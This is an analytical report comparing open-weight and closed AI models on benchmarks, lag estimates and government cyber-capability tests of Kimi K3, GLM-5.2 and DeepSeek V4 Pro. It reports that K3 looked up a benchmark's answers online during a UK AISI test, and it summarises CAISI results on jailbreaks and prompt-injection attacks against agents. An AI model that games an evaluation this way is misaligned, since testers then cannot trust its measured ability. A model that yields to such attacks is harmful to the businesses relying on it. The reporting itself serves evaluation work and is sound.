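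Small revisions also matter when models' scores are close. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one test and replaced the AI models that grade three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7, nearly as much as the gap between K3 and Fable 5. Because of such revisions, Raschka stores the version and date with every index score in his gallery of model designs.

The choice of tests also affects how far behind an open model appears to be, so two different gaps can both be correct measurements of the same model. At K3.1 Pro's launch, Willison noted that its index score of 55 was behind only Opus 5.5's 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and two other closed flagships, all at 53. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Some of the change came from new closed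 models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. But version 5.0 of the index gave a 15% weight to Terminal-Bench Science, K3.1 Pro's weakest test in Moonshot's table. By Moonshot's own figures, that test alone puts the model 3.8 index points behind Opus 5.5 and 4.5 behind GPT-6 Astra. Version 5.0 also dropped GDPval-AA, on which K3.1 Pro had nearly tied for first.

### Votes by people and by AI judges

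Some tests have no right answer to check, so testers show a judge two models' work on the same task and ask which is better. They usually convert the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one model is rated d points above another, it should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Arena ranks AI models by having people compare two models' responses to the same request and vote for the better one, without knowing which model made which. One of its leaderboards covers front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that visitors see. There, developers compare the web pages that the models make. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 entered this leaderboard in first place, with a preliminary rating of 1,679, and led in six of its seven categories.

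A blind vote removes the influence of a famous name, and real users write better requests than most test designers. The vote measures which web page a developer prefers after a short look. The voter will notice an ugly layout or a broken button, but probably not a security hole or code that will be hard to maintain. A slight preference also counts as much as an overwhelming one. K3's first place is good evidence that people like the web pages it makes, but little evidence of how well it handles other programming.

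GDPval-AA tests office work in a similar way. Artificial Analysis gives each model 220 tasks that OpenAI drew from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a report. For each pair of finished files, one of three judges ranks the two without being told which models produced them. The judges in this version are AI models, although Mozilla describes the test as expert-graded. At launch K3 had a rating of 1,668, compared with 1,743 for Sol and 1,760 for Fable 5.

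Fable 5's lead of 92 points means, by the formula, that the judges should prefer its work in about 63% of comparisons. This is a clear advantage, but a customer comparing one pair of files would still choose K3's more than a third of the time, and K3 cost about a third as much per task on the Intelligence Index. The gap to the leader shrank to 20 points with K3.1 Pro, which was rated 1,846 against 1,866 for Opus 5.5. That gap implies a 53% win rate for Opus 5.5. The July and October ratings are no more comparable than the index scores, because Artificial Analysis had recalibrated the scale by October. K3's rating on the new scale was 1,534.

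The use of AI judges makes K3's absolute level of performance uncertain. Artificial Analysis had set human performance at 1,000 on the scale it used in July, which implies that the judges would prefer K3's files to a person's about 98% of the time. That may partly reflect better work and partly the judges' preference for the way AI models write. Such a preference would largely cancel out in comparisons between two models.

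### Why two honest tests of one model differ

Two testers can follow the rules and still get different scores for the same model, often because they use different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and sets its limits. In Moonshot's Terminal-Bench 2.1 comparison, K3 ran in Moonshot's harness, Kimi Code, Sol's score came from OpenAI, which used its own harness, Codex, and the Claude scores came from Artificial Analysis, which used a third. These setups are close to how customers use the products, but they measure each model together with its software. Artificial Analysis now runs every model on Terminal-Bench in the same simple harness, which isolates the model better but may penalise one that learned to work with particular tools. K3 could be such a model, since Moonshot warns that K3's output may become very unstable if the harness does not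 return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it at each step.

Safeguards can also lower closed models' scores. When a filter on Fable 5 blocks a request, a weaker model may answer instead. This fallback happened on 35% of the tasks in Moonshot's SWE-Marathon test, and Moonshot acknowledges that it may have lowered Fable 5's score. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, 10% of the tasks triggered Sol's safeguard against cyberattacks. Customers can run into the same interruptions, so the lower scores fairly reflect the products but understate what the underlying models can do. They also give closed developers a commercial reason to loosen filters that block harmless work, because strict filters make open rivals look better.

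Reasoning effort is another source of differences. Many models can use more or fewer tokens to work through a problem before they answer, and developers tend to report scores from the highest setting, as Moonshot did for K3. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.39 with reasoning switched off and 0.52 with it on.

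Their main finding is that limiting the length of an attempt can lower a model's score. They ran 26 models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about a hacking campaign and writes a rule to detect it. The benchmark usually allows a model 70 messages per task, and a model that runs out gets zero, even for steps it has completed. DeepSeek's V4-Flash ran out on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit it always finished, and its score rose from 0.51 to at least 0.62.

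The message limit also determined which model came first. At 70 messages, K3 led with 0.69, 0.01 ahead of Sol, the best closed model. At 300, Z.ai's small GLM-5.3-Flash led with 0.74, followed by K3 at 0.72, xAI's closed Grok 4.6 at 0.71 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.69. But in another complete run at 300, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.703 and would have been third, so Garg and colleagues treat the leading models as equal. GLM-5.3-Flash's run cost $2, K3's $32 and Opus 5's $50, so a buyer had little reason to choose the most expensive model for this job, open or closed.

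### The same weights at different hosts

A customer who uses an open model through a host may get worse results than the published scores suggest. Moonshot AI found this with its K2 models, and writes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that users kept reporting strange benchmark scores after it released K2 Thinking.

Many of these cases came from wrong settings. One such setting, temperature, controls how often the software picks a next token that the model rates as less likely. K2 Thinking needed a temperature of 1.0, so Moonshot enforced that value on its own service. Other differences were harder to see. On one benchmark, Moonshot's service and another company's gave very different results, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

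Moonshot first wrote a checker for tool calls, the structured requests by which an agent runs a program or a search. The checker sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls and its faster version made 1,984, which gives an idea of the normal variation. The same model made 1,703 when hosted by Fireworks, a cloud company. All 1,703 were in the correct format, so checking only for errors would not have shown that the model made about 13% fewer calls than on Moonshot's own service.

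The later Kimi Vendor Verifier has six checks:

- whether the host enforces the right settings, which it must pass before the others start
- reading text in images, as a five-minute check that image input works at all
- harder questions about images, which expose mistakes in how the host prepares them
- competition mathematics with very long answers
- the tool-call comparison
- a full coding test, which Moonshot has not published because it needs a special test environment

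The mathematics test checks for bugs in the host's KV cache and for damage from quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Both faults can go unnoticed in short answers, because a small error at each token may have no visible effect in a paragraph but ruin a proof of 50,000 tokens. The whole procedure takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

Moonshot competes with these hosts and gains if customers distrust them, but a host can run most of the checks itself. Moonshot also works with the makers of vLLM and similar programs to fix the causes of failures. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one such effort, in which a developer used the earlier checker to debug K2's tool calls. Quantisation should be less of a risk for K3 than for many older models, because Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights and hosts have less reason to compress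 it further. Incorrect settings and cache bugs are still risks, so the pressure K3 puts on closed models depends partly on how well its hosts run it.

### Questions that leak into training

Developers train models on web text, some of which contains benchmark questions with their answers. A model that has seen an answer can repeat it without being able to solve the problem, and the developer may not know that the model has seen it. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public. An agent with internet access may also find answers during the test. According to Constantin, K3 looked up a benchmark's answers online during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

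Testers can guard against leaked answers by using questions they never publish. On AA-Briefcase, whose tasks and files are private, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1,543 in July, just behind Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of Sol at 1,501. K3 averaged 56 minutes and $10.57 per task, taking about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. K3.1 Pro also did well on AutomationBench, which tests work across business apps. Moonshot had tested K3 on 600 public tasks from this benchmark, but Artificial Analysis uses 657 unpublished ones, on which K3.1 Pro scored 73% and Opus 5.5 scored 70%. Leaked answers may have raised some of Moonshot's other scores, but they cannot explain these results on private tasks.

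A tester who uses a developer's service, as Artificial Analysis did with K3, has to send it the private test questions and rely on the developer to keep them private. With open weights, the tester can avoid this by running the model on machines the developer doesn't control, but the developers of any closed models in the comparison will still receive the questions.

### Retrieval at a million tokens

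Testers usually check whether a model can use all of a million-token window by hiding several facts, called needles, at different places in a very long text and asking the model to retrieve them. Mozilla reports that at a million tokens, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the needles and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%, although both were advertised as having the same capacity.

This result may not apply to K3. V4 Pro merges neighbouring tokens, which could blur a hidden fact, while K3 has 24 layers of full attention. As of early December 2026, neither K3 nor K3.1 Pro appears to have a public retrieval or reasoning score at a million tokens, and the available results are indirect. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, K3 scored 90.4 when Moonshot gave it the full window and let the text accumulate without summarising it. That shows K3 can work through a long search, but not how many of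 the searches came near a million tokens. On GDP.pdf, K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 31% to 26%, but those documents average about 46 pages, roughly 3% of the window's capacity. Artificial Analysis dropped its separate test of long-text reasoning from the index in version 5.0.

If V4 Pro's weakness is common among open models, closed developers can keep charging more for work on very long documents. A good result for K3 would not show that K3.1 Pro also does well, because K3.1 Pro uses at most 2,048 earlier tokens at a time in 24 of its layers. A retrieval test would measure whether it selects the right 2,048 out of a million.

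## Estimates of how many months open models lag

A gap in index points doesn't tell a developer how long its lead will last, so analysts often convert scores into time. Suppose a developer publishes an open model's weights on day D and the model scores S on some test. Then

lag at release = D − T(S)

where T(S) is the first day on which any public closed model scored S or more. This is the formula that yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used to track 324 open models. Estimates for 2026 run from about two months to ten, mostly because analysts choose different tests and average the results in different ways.

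### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied the formula on 3 December 2026 to several large open releases. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, which puts T(337) at 1 September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open model in the 29 days since K3.1 Pro's release.

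| Open model | Weights published | Closed models first reached its score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

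The dates in the third column follow from Raschka's lags. The first three are the days on which OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.5.

The best open model's lag is the time since closed models first reached its score. It grows by one day every day and falls only when someone publishes better open weights. A new closed model doesn't change the lag, even if it widens the gap in scores. Fable 5.2, which came out after K3.1 Pro, scores 368 and leads it by 31 points, but closed models had already reached K3.1 Pro's score of 337.

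The lag can change a lot between releases. K3's lag started at 95 days on 27 July. If K3 remained the best open model until K3.1 Pro's weights appeared 100 days later, the lag rose to 195 days and then dropped to 64. It averaged about 130 days, or a little over four months, from 27 July to 3 December, although neither Moonshot model was much more than three months behind when it appeared. A better open model in between would lower that average. The lag is always lowest on release day, so the same models can accurately be described as two months behind or four months behind.

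A model with a longer lag can still be the better model. Closed models passed K3's score in April and Ergo's in June, so Ergo must have scored higher than K3. Ergo's lag is nearly twice as long because Amazon published it four months after K3 came out. Ergo's result was still good for an American open model. Lambert and Brand (2026) estimate in *Podcast #21* that Chinese open models usually lag by four to six months and American ones by eight to nine.

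These lags are less precise than they look, because the closed frontier advances in jumps. Ergo scored above GPT-5.5 and no higher than Fable 5, so the formula counts from Fable 5's release. If Ergo had only matched GPT-5.5, its lag would have been 222 days instead of 175. OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis. A difference of a few weeks between two lags may therefore mean very little.

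### One scale for models from different years

The formula requires a test that covers both models and still measures a clear difference between them. The Intelligence Index is awkward to use because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in it. yaroslavvb therefore used version 4.1 scores for every model since 2023. Those tests are so hard that old models score close to zero, and the differences between them are mostly noise. This ranking put a small model called Solar Mini first among open models in early 2024, ahead of stronger ones such as Llama 2 70B, so yaroslavvb left it out. The remaining record-setting open models had lags from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, to 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3. In mid-June 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind.

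The alternative is item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate of this kind. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

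expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − B)))

C is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program fits C, B and α to all the known results at once. Two models can then share a scale even if they took different tests, provided enough of the tests overlap. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

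The same difference in general capability can look small on one benchmark and large on another, which is a good reason not to estimate a lag from a single test. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 145.4 should score 50% on both. A model eight points higher should score about 65% on WeirdML and 84% on ARC-AGI.

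Scores on Epoch's combined scale can shift because Epoch fits all the models together, so new results can change the scores of old ones. The original Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in Epoch's October 2025 data and 140.6 in its May 2026 data, though the model had not changed. The difference is nearly six points, while the average gap between open and closed models is only about eight.

The choice of index has already changed the apparent trend. In June 2026 a chart based on the Intelligence Index seemed to show the lag collapsing. The post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated the calculation with ECI and did not find the collapse. It suggests that the Intelligence Index is misleading because it doesn't use a logistic curve like the one above. That can't be the whole explanation, because a lag depends only on which models scored higher, and rescaling an index without changing the order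 of its scores leaves every lag unchanged. The two indexes must rank some models differently, which they do because they contain different tests and combine them differently.

### Epoch's three months and four months

Epoch AI has published two general estimates of how far open models lag. The first, in October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The second, in May 2026, put the average lag since January at four months and the average gap at 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11.

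These figures are weak evidence that the lag is growing. Four months lies well inside the October interval, and Epoch changed its averaging method between the two estimates. For the October estimate, it plotted the best closed and best open scores over time, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines across all the levels that both had reached. For the May estimate, it took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and averaged how long before that day the closed frontier had been at the same level. The newer method therefore includes the days when the best open model is getting old.

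Both estimates can also count an open model as having caught up when it scores slightly lower than the closed one. In October, Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. In May, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, refitted the index to each sample, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six. Raschka's calculation makes no allowance for ties, so it is fairer to compare it with the six-month figure.

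Epoch's 8-point gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The uncertainty in the scores is a reason to be generous to open models. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model in April 2026, had an estimated ECI of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes Epoch's estimate of 158.2 for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. The two models are easier to tell apart than the interval implies, because much of the uncertainty moves the scores of all new models up or down together. Epoch accounts for this by comparing models within the same sample.

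Mozilla reported from Epoch's data that the gap had narrowed to five points by 1 September. The top score among closed models then rose. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166 points each, and scored Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra higher.

### Public tests and private tests

Epoch warns that its estimates may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported in 2025 that open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on one such benchmark, WeirdML. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model had matched it on WeirdML, although DeepSeek-R1 had matched it on the Progress Index in 130 days.

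A later analysis by WeirdML extended the site's method to 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public. On most benchmarks, it set a score threshold every five percentage points. It then measured the time from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open model did, which gave about 110 delays. In 2026 open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The delays had been shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since.

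Such delays tend to be longer than a lag at release because one open model can pass several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed months earlier. Suppose closed models pass 40% in January, 45% in March and 50% in May, and an open model goes straight to 50% in August. Its lag at release is three months, but the delays for the three thresholds are seven, five and three months, which average five. Kimi K2.5 added a delay of about ten months in this way on ARC-AGI-2, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier when it came out. The figure of 8 to 10 months therefore doesn't contradict Raschka's 64 days.

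The contrast between private and public tests is more informative, because both sets of tests went through the same procedure. One would expect this contrast if open developers train more heavily towards public tests, either by letting answers slip into the training text or by training models on very similar tasks. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of this.

This may not explain the whole difference. The tests that the 17-benchmark study classed as reasoning were all private, so subject matter may account for part of it. Testers with secret questions also often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and testers had sent ARC-AGI questions through closed developers' services. This exposure could have helped closed models and lengthened the measured lag. Some gap on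 private tests is very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

The lag is probably also longer for newer kinds of work. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) explains that the leading American companies pay very high prices for new practice environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers close behind buy them later at a steep discount. This lets the followers keep up in coding, where plenty of material is also public. Lambert expects them to struggle more in fields such as accounting, law and health care, which have more private data and fewer good tests. Existing benchmarks may therefore understate the lag for the work that closed developers are now moving into. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the lag in cybersecurity is longer than Epoch's general average.

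### Estimates from the length of tasks

Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to estimate that open models lag by about 4.4 months. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The estimate of 4.4 months is calculated from two trends, not observed between two releases. Mozilla found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and that the length of task closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. A 1.74-fold increase is 0.8 of a doubling (2^0.8 = 1.74), so it takes closed models 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months.

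Mozilla calls its fit a simplified reproduction. The closed model it cites, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so a ratio of 1.74 would put open models at about seven hours. Mozilla's conclusion that either kind of model is good enough for tasks under eight hours is too strong, because a horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. A customer who needs a 90% success rate can use either kind only for much shorter tasks.

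When ECI launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the result of 0.8 of a doubling equals four points, which is close to the five points Mozilla recorded in September but half the average Epoch found for the first five months of the year. The rule is rough and the ratio may have changed since then, so the mismatch does not prove either estimate wrong. But the agreement between Mozilla's 4.4 months and Epoch's four is less meaningful than it looks, because Epoch's figure depends on its rule for ties.

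### Comparing models within an era

Cloutier and colleagues object to drawing one line through all these years. They argue that every benchmark belongs to the period that produced it. Once developers have trained towards a test and nearly solved it, the test stops measuring anything of interest. They therefore divide the history of language models into three eras:

- early scaling, from 2022 to 2024, with school mathematics, short programs and general knowledge as the main tests
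- reasoning, which began with o1-preview in September 2024 and brought harder mathematics and expert questions
- agents, from 2025, with long tasks in coding, web research and office work.

The researchers chose a set of benchmarks for each era and ran most of them themselves. They scaled the scores so that the best result on each benchmark was 100, then averaged them. They measured how long open models took to overtake the first closed model of the era. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

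They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. But three eras give only two ratios, and the second depends on which model is used as the starting point. The fall from 8.5 months is almost a halving if the starting point is Opus 4.5, but less than a third if it is GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their own tests. They prefer Opus 4.5 because experts regarded it as the first reliable agent. That is a reasonable historical judgement, but the scores don't establish it.

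Their account of the cycle is more persuasive than the halving. A closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead. Competitors work out what it did, partly by distillation, and close the gap until the next jump. A trend line fitted to the second half of this cycle will show steady convergence, while one that starts just before a jump will show open models falling behind.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, gives an idea of how much depends on the tests. Four analyses place it very differently:

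- On the Progress Index it was 71 days behind.
- On ECI it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, so it had no lag at all.
- On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the first era, it finally passed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models took until December to match GPT-4o.
- On WeirdML it matched GPT-4, more than a year late.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

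All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the model for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They assume for the sake of argument that Anthropic finished Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, in which case it would have waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. On that assumption, Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5's release but 289 days after Anthropic finished Mythos.

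That figure overstates the difference in skill, because open developers also have their models before the public does. Moonshot, for example, trained K3.1 Pro and put it on sale before publishing the weights. A fair comparison would use the date each developer finished training, which developers rarely disclose. Cloutier and colleagues add that long delays are not new, so the delays don't explain why the measured lag has shortened since GPT-4.

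The public release date is the right one to use for prices, because customers can't buy an unreleased model. The date when the developer first had the model internally matters more for investment, because a closed developer can use an unreleased model in its own research and knows better than outsiders how large its lead is. How much a lead of a given length is worth is a separate economic question.

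### Forecasts of parity

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) plotted open models' lag on the Intelligence Index month by month. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a simple straight-line forecast put it at zero on 3 December 2026.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the title seriously and tested it by repeating the calculation for each of the 18 benchmarks whose results Artificial Analysis publishes. The average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests had grown moderately. Artificial Analysis's data thus supported both a forecast of parity by the end of the year and a forecast of no change.

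On 3 December, Raschka found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on the Progress Index. The forecast of parity was wrong. The flat line was closer, especially when compared with the average lag since July, about 130 days, rather than with a single day's value. The test is inexact because a lag on one combined index can differ from an average of 18 lags.

The forecast came closer on the index Dborin had used. When K3.1 Pro launched, only Opus 5.5 scored higher on that index, so the lag could be no longer than the time since Opus 5.5's release. K3.1 Pro didn't stay that close to the top, partly because Artificial Analysis revised the index. Anyone forecasting an index over six months has to predict how its maintainers will change it as well as how the models will improve.

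A deeper problem with the straight line is that it continues past zero, which would mean that open models soon reach each new level before closed ones. That could happen, but not through the process that Cloutier and colleagues describe, in which open developers catch up by copying advances and training on closed models' outputs. Open developers have less to copy as they get closer, so the lag should level off above zero unless they make the next big advance themselves.

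Mozilla's figures for task length have the same weakness. They give a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones, so open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075, of a doubling per month. At that rate they would close the gap of 0.8 of a doubling in about eleven months, or by the summer of 2027 if the count starts with Mozilla's September report. Mozilla doesn't make this forecast, and its remark that the gap resets with every release cycle fits poorly with steady convergence. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the doubling time for open models were 4.9 months instead of 3.9, parity would take about three years.

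## Tests by government institutes and security firms

The indexes behind those forecasts mostly measure useful work. Government institutes and security firms also test how much a model could help an attacker, which is most directly relevant to decisions about safeguards. The two main official testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Much of what they publish about open-weight models is about hacking.

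### CAISI's scoring scale

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines the results of many benchmarks using item response theory, as Epoch does, but leaves out the slope α, so it treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. The agency fitted general ability and hacking ability separately, using 15 benchmarks and 35 models for general ability.

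On CAISI's charts, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gap of d points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400), so a 200-point gap multiplies them by about 3.2. This is the Elo formula, with a task in place of the opponent.

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, a model 200 points higher should solve it 26% of the time, and one 400 points higher 53% of the time. On a task the first model solves 90% of the time, a model 400 points higher should succeed 99% of the time. Two models that score almost the same on an easy test can therefore score very differently on a hard one.

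### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had estimated three to six months in its own technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. yaroslavvb calculated a gap of 2.2 months on the Intelligence Index. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, includes scores that help explain why these estimates differ.

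| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public coding tasks) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private coding tasks) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | about 32 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
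| ExploitBench (attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 | n/a | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

The open models nearly match the closed ones on the science questions but score about half as much as the best closed model on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

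This is further evidence that open models do worse on private tests. Bad hosting probably did not cause the difference, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks. But PortBench uses a different kind of task from SWE-Bench, so the test being private may not explain the whole difference.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's general ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, a lag of about six months. It put V4 Pro's lag at eight months, which implies the frontier level of about August 2025. CAISI's estimates therefore place the two models four months of frontier progress apart, though their scores differ by at most about two points on each of the seven non-hacking tests in the July report. GLM-5.2's better hacking scores may explain some of this, but a difference of a month or two between such estimates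 shouldn't carry much weight.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, in February 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, reported the same four-month lag on short tasks. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Each task tested one skill and was assigned to one of four levels, from technical novice to expert. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4 Pro.

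The lag was longer on a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack from an initial foothold. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months, while V4 Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. UK AISI treats range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges to test on and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill to continue or has lost track of a long plan. For open models released from January to September 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

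Price matters as well as skill. At the developers' listed prices, one long run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. UK AISI used other hosts for the open models, so it may have paid different prices for them.

In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. Stock jailbreaks (ready-made prompts for getting around refusals) often made its answers less detailed. Since anyone hosting the weights can remove the refusals, CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on the potential for misuse.

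A business that wants an agent to read its email worries instead that a hostile message might take control of the agent. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. It held out longer than other open models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it, but not as long as the American closed models, which could therefore still offer such a business better protection.

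### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The assessment is based on two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not reach the highest milestone on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20.

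*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that those closed models averaged 76.2% and that the institutes had not named them. The average is far above the 57.2% that CAISI had just recorded for Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, so newer models must have raised it. Some of those newer models, like Mythos Preview, may not have been available to the general public.

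The second test was a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. UK AISI thinks the path would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable closed models step 28.5. These averages are hard to convert into skill because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. K3's average is 60% of the closed models' average, but K3 is less than 60% of the way to their level of skill.

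K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best two closed models had done so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it and gave it a way in. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route for the attack. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

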